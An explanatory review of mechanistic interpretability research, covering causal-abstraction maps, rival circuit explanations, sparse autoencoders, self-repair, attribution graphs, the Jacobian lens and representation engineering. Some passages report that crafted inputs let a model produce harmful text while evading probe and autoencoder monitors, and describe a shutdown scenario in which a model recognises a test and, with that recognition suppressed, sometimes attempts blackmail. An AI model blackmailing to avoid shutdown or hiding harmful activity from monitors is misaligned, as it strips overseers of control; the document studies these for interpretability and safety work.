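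The team also trained such maps. In one task, a small network received four lists of numbers and had to say whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. The proposed algorithm worked out the two equalities separately and then compared them. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the coordinates, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, as if the network had stored the equalities in a usable form only in earlier layers. With a flexible non-linear map, itself a small neural network, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights that nobody had trained. (One algorithm, which copied the first list into a variable, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their maps weren't powerful enough.)

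The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical prompt introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with Kristi giving something to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores the order of the names and uses it to pick the answer. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map, the accuracy was 100% even for untrained models of every size.

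A perfect score on a random network is evidence about the map, since the network has learned nothing. Philosophers of reduction had already recognised a similar problem. Nagel required the lower-level side of a bridge law to have a role in the lower-level theory, and the generalised Nagel-Schaffner model rules out auxiliary assumptions that entail the higher-level law by themselves. A map that contains the whole algorithm violates the spirit of both rules.

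The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope. Sutter and his colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also be solving part of the task themselves. The same concern applies to the network with three neurons, where a rotation that uses the sum and difference of x and y would pass every swap. There is also evidence that some networks encode some information non-linearly, which researchers could miss if they allow only linear maps.

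Testing on new cases avoids that assumption. When the team trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A map that showed where the network stores the order of the names should have worked for any names. But the same kind of map did well on new sentences with familiar names, so the test can miss this failure when the new cases are too similar to the old ones.

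### Thousands of explanations for one network

Even with a restricted map, more than one explanation can fit a network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for rival explanations in networks small enough for a computer to check nearly every possibility. Its main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. One algorithm could work out "A or B" and "A and B", then answer 1 if only the first is true. Another could work out "A without B" and "B without A", then answer 1 if either is true. Both algorithms always give the right answer, but their intermediate steps differ.

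The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The team first ran every possible circuit as if it were a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading counted only if computing with the neurons and then translating gave the same result as translating and then computing with the gates. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

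They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where the algorithms' variables might be. Both algorithms fitted the network with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 ways.

Some of this disagreement may be shallow. Suppose a neuron's activation is A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1. The neuron computes OR if researchers count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if they count only activations above 1.5. Both descriptions are correct, and they conflict only because a logic gate has two possible outputs and can't represent all three values of the sum.

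The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss, because they consist of different parts. But a circuit that can compute XOR on its own isn't necessarily the one that computes it in the complete network, which may contain redundant parts. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also require researchers to justify leaving a component out. They point out that interchange-intervention accuracy doesn't fully implement causal abstraction, which has to account for all the states of the network.

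The problem was worse in larger networks. The team trained other networks on single logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the team started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. These counts are too low because the team skipped the larger circuits.

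Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the effect stopped being significant beyond four gates. This gives some hope for language models, which have far more to learn. The researchers accept that large models may differ from toy ones, but think anyone who expects the problem to vanish has to show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone, so the full network has either no working circuit or at least that many.

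Whether this matters depends on what people want from an explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics give identical predictions, and physicists don't have to choose between them. Someone who only wants to predict or steer a network could take the same attitude. But anyone who wants to say which steps the network performs needs a reason to prefer one explanation.

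### Features that split

Researchers face a similar choice when they look for features in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train on the model's activations. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few of these patterns. Researchers hope each pattern encodes one recognisable property of the text.

However, researchers have to choose the size of the dictionary. In a larger one, a single feature may split into several narrower ones. For example, a pattern for cities might become separate patterns for French and German cities. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers have no principled way to choose between the coarser and finer sets.

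The features that a sparse autoencoder finds depend on chance as well as size. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on autoencoders that started from different random numbers. Individual features varied between them, but the subspaces that the features occupied were reproducible. In the same way, two people could describe positions on the same floor using different directions, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

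One proposed solution to splitting changes what counts as a simple description. Sparse autoencoders are usually trained to use few features at a time, and this can reward splitting, because one narrow feature may do the work of two broad ones. Kola Ayonrinde and his colleagues measured the length of the description in bits instead. Picking one feature from a dictionary of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and picking one from a dictionary of a million takes about 20. So two features from the small dictionary cost the same as one from the large dictionary, and splitting brings no gain. (This leaves out the bits needed to say how strong each feature is.)

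Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, report that the change prevented unwanted splitting, gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size, and made the explanation unique. But a rule that always picks the shortest description may produce a single winner whether or not the network works that way. Interventions on the features still have to show that the network uses them. The method also assumes from the start that features are sparse and combine by simple addition. (How useful the features are in practice is a separate question.)

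### Can we rank the explanations?

Two teams studying how networks learn algebraic operations proposed conflicting mechanisms for what appeared to be the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this case to argue that researchers need general criteria for choosing between explanations. They draw on the philosophy of science for a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy on existing data, fruitfulness in predicting new data, simplicity, and unification, which connects observations that seemed unrelated.

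Another virtue, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. If someone can adjust an explanation to fit whatever happens, its success means little. They call an explanation hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability of the observed data according to the explanation. Applying this to the 85 XOR circuits shows how much depends on the second term. Each circuit fits the data perfectly, so its accuracy is 1, the logarithm is 0, and only complexity is left. Complexity could mean the number of parts, the length of the description or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that how to measure simplicity in interpretability is still an open question. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity would settle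 the matter anyway. They ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it involves one extra neuron.

A method called compact proofs makes simplicity more concrete. Researchers use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Running Nanda's addition network on all 12,769 pairs of inputs gives its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. Someone who understands the algorithm may be able to prove a useful bound with less computation. So a good explanation should make the proof shorter, the bound tighter, or both. Nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds this way for much larger models.

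Fruitfulness seems more useful when rival explanations all fit the existing data. The maps that failed on new names had done well on the old ones. In the Pizza network, the algorithm predicted mistakes on nearly opposite numbers once researchers kept only one circle. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for such breakdowns and for unexpected behaviour in unusual cases, because they can reveal which algorithm a network uses. They object to treating the study of behaviour as a rival to the study of mechanisms.

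### One true decomposition

Williams and his co-authors also criticise the assumption of a "One True Decomposition", a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules, and no level is the only mechanistic one. Which level matters most depends on whether someone wants to control a network's outputs, detect deception or understand how it handles new inputs. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only for people who expect to find one true set of features. Williams and his co-authors add that interpretability researchers can reject the charge of reductionism, because a mechanistic approach doesn't have to treat lower levels as more important or more real.

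Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to disagree. They think a trained network that generalises contains an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and they argue that it is unique. But they accept that the best explanation for someone depends on their concepts and purposes. For example, someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. The two positions are therefore largely compatible, since many descriptions can be useful and still be more or less faithful to one underlying process.

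People might not be able to use the ideal explanation even if they had it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that a network might rely on concepts no human can understand. They hope this is rare, but that is a conjecture they do not prove. They also think that turning low-level explanations into higher-level ones may be difficult or even impossible, and compare this with the unsettled question of whether the laws of thermodynamics can be derived from particle physics.

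Pluralism works well when descriptions differ in how detailed they are. For example, a network's pattern for cities can consist of narrower patterns for French cities and German cities. Pluralism helps less with the XOR networks. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour to be explained and the type of explanation, so a difference in purpose couldn't account for the conflict between explanations. No purpose could make it true that a network both adds x and y before it uses z and adds y and z before it uses x. A difference in purpose also can't explain why dictionaries of the same size differ when only their random starting points vary.

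### From a finding to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues look at how much each kind of evidence allows researchers to conclude. They propose five principles, along with a preliminary one about measurement:

- Ask how far a result depends on the method of measurement. Activation patching, for instance, can give different results depending on how researchers alter the input and score the output.
- Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
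- Don't assume that a network uses information merely because the information is present.
- Don't assume that you know what a component does merely because it affects the behaviour.
- Work out how the components depend on one another.
- Look for what stays the same across tasks, models and training runs, and then reconsider what to study.

Songbirds illustrate the difference between affecting a behaviour and having a particular role in it. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but the singing recovers after the region is permanently destroyed. The sudden silencing also disturbs connected regions, so that experiment alone would exaggerate what the silenced region does. In language models too, later components sometimes make up for part of the loss after researchers remove an attention head.

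An experiment on mice shows a way to find out how parts depend on each other. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Both results were needed to show that either side can keep the plan going and restore it in the other.

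These principles can keep researchers from claiming too much, though they don't provide a way to pick one of the 45,543 readings of the XOR network. For example, interchange interventions can show that a network uses some information without showing how the network computes it. With sparse autoencoders, researchers who want stable results could study the subspaces that recur instead of individual features that don't. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that the algorithms of some circuits in language models stay fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, even when different components carry them out.

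Researchers need a further experiment of this kind for the network that adds three numbers. If a layer has kept only x + y and z, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) must produce identical activations there. If three neurons carry the numbers separately, the activations will differ, even though both networks pass every swap test. A real language model may keep copies of its inputs after combining them, so a difference wouldn't prove that it hadn't computed the sum. Researchers would also have to change the copies of x and y while holding the supposed sum fixed, and see whether the answer changed.

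## Do the mechanisms found so far add up to an explanation of a whole model?

Nanda's team explained nearly everything a one-layer network does, but that network has only one task. A language model has many layers and can do many different things, and researchers have mostly explained it one behaviour at a time. Whether those explanations can be combined into an account of the whole model depends on how much each one leaves out and whether it still holds when the prompt or the model changes. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) reviewed the field in *Unboxing the Black Box* and judged that most research tackles parts of the goal, such as locating a feature or finding a circuit, and falls short of an understanding of the whole.

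### Two early circuits

In 2022, Kevin Wang and his colleagues published a circuit from the language model GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "After Ana and Tom got to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Ana". The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "Tom" appears twice, others use this to direct attention away from "Tom", and a last group copies the remaining name into the answer. When the researchers left these heads intact and replaced the output of the others with averages, the model kept about 87% of its usual preference for the right name. The circuit therefore accounts for most of this preference, but only in one kind of sentence.

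In 2023, Tom Lieberum and his colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the same approach on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions and found heads that pick out the letter of the correct option, partly by using the option's position in the list. This account worked well when the options were labelled A, B, C and D, but it explained only part of what the heads did when the labels were random letters. The researchers tried to explain only how Chinchilla gets from the correct answer to its letter, not how it determines which answer is correct.

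### What self-repair does to ablation

When Wang's team switched off the heads that copy the name, other heads that normally contribute little began to copy it instead. In 2023, Tom McGrath and his colleagues studied this kind of self-repair in a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters. Using prompts that tested the model's recall of facts, they measured each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's answer and how far that score fell when they removed the layer. For some layers, the fall was much smaller than the contribution, because later layers typically restored about 70% of the original output.

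Suppose a layer adds 10 points to the score of the right answer. If researchers remove the layer and later layers make up 7 of those points, the score falls by only 3. Treating that fall as the layer's normal contribution would underestimate it by 70%. A doctor would make the same mistake by concluding that a kidney had done very little because the patient stayed healthy without it.

Backups also prevent researchers from adding up the results of separate ablations. If head A supplies all 10 points and head B takes over only when A is missing, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both loses all 10 points. An explanation of the whole model built from single ablations would leave out both heads. Testing pairs would catch this case, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and nobody knows in advance how many backups there are.

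Backups account for only part of the restored output. McGrath's team found that some late layers normally lower the score of the leading answer. If an earlier layer stops raising that score, the late layers lower it by less. For example, a late layer that halved every score would turn a loss of 6 points into a loss of 3 without containing a backup.

A small fall in performance could therefore mean that the component contributes little, that something else replaced it, or that a later layer stopped suppressing the answer. Researchers can separate these possibilities by measuring direct contributions, or by holding the later layers at their original activations while they remove the component. However, the second method combines activations that the network might never produce together. The amount of self-repair also varies between inputs, as Hu and colleagues point out, so researchers cannot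 apply a single correction to every result.

McGrath's model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups. A network that repairs itself can still be explained mechanistically, since backups are mechanisms too. But a complete explanation has to cover what the parts would do if other parts failed, which researchers can't learn by watching a working network.

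### Sparse autoencoders and a simple baseline

Attention heads and layers may also be the wrong units to study, because each takes part in many computations. Researchers hoped that the features found by sparse autoencoders would be better units. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if these features capture the concepts a model uses, they should help with some practical task outside interpretability.

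They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The team trained its detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on other datasets, which had different jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful in different ways.

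The baseline was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations in a layer and compares it with a threshold. The weights are fitted to labelled examples. The researchers expected a detector built from a few features to work better on new kinds of prompt, because it would be less likely to fit accidental differences between the training examples.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. No single feature could separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind. It did clearly worse on the different jailbreaks and disguises, and training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

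The linear probe detects harmful intent better than the features do, but it isn't a better explanation, because it doesn't explain how Gemma recognises that intent. The team also found more direct evidence against the features. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations did significantly worse on the new kinds of prompt than one trained on the original activations, so the full set of features had lost information that was present in the model.

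Smith and his co-authors don't know whether the autoencoder missed a concept or the model has no single concept of harmful intent. If the model has none, the case resembles dominance in genetics, where one higher-level term covers several lower-level causes. The autoencoder helped them discover that their harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, but they thought they could plausibly have found this without it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study from the same year, found that simple methods matched autoencoders at spotting this kind of problem, and that adding autoencoders to a set of simple detectors did not consistently improve results.

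Google DeepMind's team deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders after these results, but kept them as a tool. Linear probes also have serious limits. Luke Bailey and his colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can design inputs that make a model produce harmful text while its activations look harmless. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and monitors based on linear probes or sparse autoencoders caught almost none of them.

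### Tracing one answer at a time

Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used features for a more ambitious purpose, which was to map the steps that lead from a prompt to an answer. They developed the method at Anthropic on an 18-layer model, and the company also applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt. Researchers build it in five steps:

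1. Train a substitute for part of the model. Besides attention heads, each layer has a block of ordinary neurons. A second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, learns to reproduce the output of these blocks using features, only a few of which are active at a time.
2. Run the prompt through the original model and keep the attention weights that it computes. Record whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce as "error nodes".
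3. Calculate how much each feature, error node and input token adds to each later feature and to each possible next word. With the attention weights fixed, these contributions simply add up.
4. Remove the weakest connections, then group similar features and label them according to the texts that activate them.
5. Change some features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

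When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for capital cities to favour "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state as a step towards the answer.

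The error nodes make the graph's inputs add up to the right total, but they don't explain anything. Suppose the features that favour "Austin" receive a total input of 10, of which 5 comes from the Texas features, 3 from the features for capitals and 2 from error nodes. The graph includes all of the input, but a fifth of it is unexplained.

Anthropic's researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure of a quarter is rough because it depends on what the researchers found satisfying and which prompts they chose. A stricter test is to replace the model's blocks with the transcoder trained to reproduce their output. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of study notes on the paper, the most likely next word with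 the largest transcoder matched the original model's on 50% of prompts.

Because the method keeps the attention weights fixed, the graph can show that a head carried information about Dallas to the end of the sentence, but it also can't explain why the head attended to Dallas. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention in terms of features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) starts with attention instead, looking for the signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another. Its method needs only one run of the model and no substitute network.

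The attribution graph method has carried over well to other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version for open-weight models, and Neuronpedia describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. The individual findings are harder to generalise, because each graph covers a single prompt. The graph for Dallas can't show whether Claude would use a similar route for a town that rarely appeared in its training data.

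### Words a model could say

The most extensive work of 2026 looks for something shared by many prompts. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer:

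J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the final layer for the same token or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. The researchers combine this average with the weights that turn the model's final activations into token scores, which gives one pattern, or J-lens vector, for each token in the model's vocabulary.

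The lens averages a pattern's effects across texts, so it can miss a pattern whose effects cancel out. If strengthening a pattern raises the score of "spider" by 2, 3 and 4 in three different texts, the average is 3 and the pattern stands out. If it raises the score by 4 in one text and lowers it by 4 in another, the average is 0 and the lens misses it, even though the pattern matters in both. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) analysed this preference in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They found that the lens favours "coherent" features, and that they could predict how its response would change when they altered a task to make the features more or less coherent.

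Gurnee and colleagues tested their vectors on prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its vector was active in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

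A broader test checked whether the same swap would change the answers to several questions. For instance, replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the vectors for number words may not match the model's own patterns for numbers.

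Typically about 25 vectors are active at once, and the researchers call the set of such combinations the J-space. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the behaviour it explains. For 90 two-step questions, the team built a pattern for the unstated intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part made up only about 10% to 15% of the pattern's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the team stopped that part from affecting the J-space. In Woodward's terms, most of the variation made no difference to these answers.

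The J-space helps explain answers that depend on an unstated step, but explains little about how the model writes grammatical Spanish. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space as the model read a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active J-space vectors at each token across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but had much less effect on how well the model predicted ordinary text.

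Even for the two-step questions, the explanation has gaps, because the J-lens finds intermediate concepts but not how the model gets from one to the next. It can show that "spider" is active without showing how the model got there from "spins webs", or how it gets from "spider" to 8. On the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the J-lens readings in turn in successive layers of Opus 4.5. These readings don't show how the model doubles 21, whereas Nanda's team could write down the formulas that their network used for addition. Gurnee and colleagues say that they haven't identified what causes a concept to enter the J-space, and that they can't predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

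### From word patterns to conduct

Gurnee's team also tried to explain behaviour that matters for safety. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 is given information that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. It didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and in 71% of them its reasoning described the situation as a test. When the researchers removed vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", that share fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still didn't in the other 167, so recognising the test explains at most part of its good behaviour.

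A training experiment allows a more precise estimate of how much the known mechanisms leave unexplained. Researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write about honesty and other principles when it was interrupted during a task and asked to reflect. It then behaved more honestly in later tests, even though nobody asked it to reflect. The researchers then removed the vectors for words about ethics and reflection that the training had made more active. In the scores below, 0 is the most honest and 1 is the least.

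| Test | Before training | After training | Before training, vectors removed | After training, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting to a made-up software bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Refusing a hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the first test, training improved the score by 0.18. With the vectors removed, the trained model was only 0.03 better than the untrained one, so the vectors explain about five sixths of the improvement. On the second test, which measures a different kind of dishonesty, removing the vectors made both models worse. The trained model was 0.33 better than the untrained one with the vectors and still 0.25 better without them, so they explain only about a quarter of the improvement.

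### The same experiments on another model

Neel Nanda, the first author of the study of the network that adds, repeated several of these experiments with two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. His results appear alongside the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nanda considers the core claims replicated and finds the evidence for a shared working memory convincing. The details replicated less well. Swapping vectors had only a weak effect on what the model reported, and the boundaries between groups of layers were less clear. Tests with words in several languages succeeded, but tests with arithmetic and planned rhymes failed. Nanda thinks the failures may be due to mistakes in the replication or the limits of a weaker model.

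On two-step questions in Qwen, swapping the vector for the final answer always worked better than swapping the one for the intermediate step. Qwen may therefore never have computed the intermediate step separately. If the pattern for "Paris" is roughly the pattern for "France" plus a pattern for capital cities, swapping "France" for "China" also turns "Paris" into something close to "Beijing", even if the model doesn't compute the country first. Gurnee's team had checked for this in Sonnet 4.5 and found that swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, as one would expect if the model computes the concept first. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy to reveal such a difference.

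Nanda's commentary also questions the blackmail result. Removing the vector for "fake" may change the model's behaviour only by stopping it from writing that word, since what the model writes affects what it does next. He expects that recognising the test has some effect of its own, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of writing the word. He describes the J-lens as a way to find a model's variables rather than its algorithms, and expects it to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

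### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Better tools may not be enough if the search itself is too difficult. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how the work of finding circuits grows with the size of a network. One version of the problem is to find the smallest set of components that is enough to produce a given behaviour. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads alone form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets, far too many to check one by one, so the search is practical only if there is a shortcut. Sorting has such a shortcut, which is why a computer can sort 144 cards instantly even though there are even more ways to order them.

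For many versions of the problem, Adolfi and his co-authors proved that no shortcut always works, given standard assumptions in computer science. These versions are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems that arise for finite magnets. Many stay hard even if the network has only a few layers, the circuit is small, or researchers accept an approximate answer.

Some less demanding versions of the problem are easy. Suppose someone lists the 144 heads and removes them in order. The complete model produces the behaviour and the model with no heads doesn't, so at some point removing one more head must break the behaviour. Testing the model at the halfway point shows which half of the list contains such a point, and repeating this finds one after at most eight tests. The heads that remain just before that point form a working circuit, and at least one of them is necessary to it. But the circuit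 may also contain dozens of heads that it doesn't need.

These proofs concern the worst case, in simple networks without attention. Networks that have learned a real task may be much easier to analyse. The proofs don't rule out finding a circuit, as Wang's team did. But the team couldn't be sure its circuit was the smallest, and the proofs make it unlikely that any efficient method could guarantee finding the smallest circuit in every network. So part of the difficulty in explaining a whole model is the practical kind Anderson described, where people know all the rules but can't carry out the calculation.

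### Patches made of different parts

The explanations found so far look a lot like Schaffner's patchy explanations. Each study explains some behaviour in one or a few models, for a limited range of prompts. The researchers select a few causes from a much larger system and test them by intervening, as in the research on worms that feed in groups.

However, these patches are harder to join than those in biology. Two laboratories that study the ASH neurons of *C. elegans* are studying the same cells, so each can use the other's results. Wang's circuit is made of attention heads, an attribution graph mostly of transcoder features, and the J-space of patterns named after words. To combine these findings into a larger mechanism, researchers would first have to work out how the parts correspond.

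Gurnee and colleagues have begun to do this. They used the model's weights to identify the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that seemed best suited to carrying J-space patterns from one token to another. They then inserted a concept into the activations for a user's message and asked the model whether it noticed one. The model reported the concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after they switched off those heads. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads didn't lower the rate. This result connects J-space patterns, one of the new kinds of part, to attention heads, one of the old, but it doesn't show what each head does.

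The gaps have different causes, as they did in biology. Some exist because the research is unfinished. The first attribution graphs left out attention, for example, and Anthropic's researchers began to add it within months. Other gaps come from a mismatch between human concepts and the model's own patterns. The J-lens can label a concept only if a single token stands for it, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. Vectors for longer phrases may solve that problem, but more data won't produce a feature for harmful intent if the model doesn't represent it as one thing.

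Researchers can now explain something about much larger models than they could in 2022, and with fewer resources. Nanda needed only 25 short texts to build a J-lens for Qwen, and four were enough for a rough version on a model with 397 billion parameters. It is less clear whether the unexplained share of a model is shrinking. Wang's team measured how much of a preference its circuit preserved, Ameisen's group counted prompts, and Gurnee's counted successful swaps. The models also differed, so a higher figure in a later study doesn't mean that a smaller share is unexplained. To measure progress, researchers would have to apply each new method to the same model and prompts. Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test could serve this purpose for one behaviour, because researchers can check whether later methods match the same linear probe.

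## What can be learned about a network without starting from its parts?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that explaining a neural network through its neurons and circuits is probably hopeless. They think researchers should look for higher-level regularities first, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracing every molecule of air.

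### The complex-systems critique

Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a complex system as a huge number of components joined by countless weak, nonlinear connections, in which doubling a cause need not double its effect. The whole has properties that a smaller number of the same components would lack. Biologists therefore don't work upwards from subatomic particles, and few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider today's AI models complex systems too. They say the models became complex because more complex networks turned out to be more powerful.

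People often can't explain their own decisions either. A driver may be unable to say why she picked one parking space over the one beside it, because the choice came from many small influences she never noticed. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no good reason to assume that a model of similar complexity reaches its answers by steps a person could follow.

They also argue from size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, so the model is about a billion times larger. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model. A short explanation would also have to leave out the rare situations that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

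This is a strong argument against anyone who hopes for a paragraph that predicts everything a model will do. But an explanation doesn't have to replace the thing it explains. A telephone directory may have a thousand pages, yet one sentence is enough to explain how to find a number in it. In the same way, a short account of how a model retrieves facts could be correct even though no short text could contain all the facts. A large number of weights doesn't prove that a mechanism is complicated, either. Nanda's addition network has about 227,000 adjustable numbers, and five circles account for nearly everything it does. (Addition has a simple rule, of course, and many of the things language models do may not.)

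Hendrycks and Hiscott support their case with the disappointing record of interpretability research, including the work on circuits and sparse autoencoders. Their older examples include a 2021 study in which researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in the language model BERT. The pattern vanished when they used a different collection of texts. This is good evidence against trusting a neuron's label after one test, but labels for larger patterns need the same check.

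### Representation engineering

Hendrycks had helped to set out an alternative two years earlier, in *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies representations, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons. It cites Anderson's "More Is Different" to argue that scientists need to examine complex phenomena from the top down as well as from the bottom up.

"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" accepts that a network's representations can be derived from the interactions of its neurons, and that a computer program can in principle be understood from its low-level instructions. But it doubts that this is a useful way to study either. It says representation engineering is not applied mechanistic interpretability, "just as biology is not applied chemistry". It still calls for research in both directions, with "staircases" between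 the levels. The 2025 article goes further and recommends spending less on mechanistic interpretability and planning on the assumption that it will fail.

The 2023 paper also makes the stronger claim that circuits are unlikely to explain a network fully, even in principle. One reason it gives is that networks often keep working after researchers remove whole layers. The other is that emergent phenomena are, by definition, absent from the parts. But a mechanism can include backups, and organisational emergence, as in the toothpick catapult, doesn't rule out a mechanism.

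### From contrasting prompts to a direction

To find a representation of honesty, the researchers compare the same model in two conditions:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Both might contain the same true statement, with an instruction to be honest in one prompt and dishonest in the other.
2. Run the model on both prompts and record the activations at matching tokens in a chosen layer.
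3. Subtract one set of activations from the other. Whatever the prompts have in common, such as their topic, mostly cancels out.
4. Repeat this for other pairs and find the direction that the differences share.
5. To read a new text, measure how far its activations lie along that direction. To steer the model, add or subtract the direction while the model runs.

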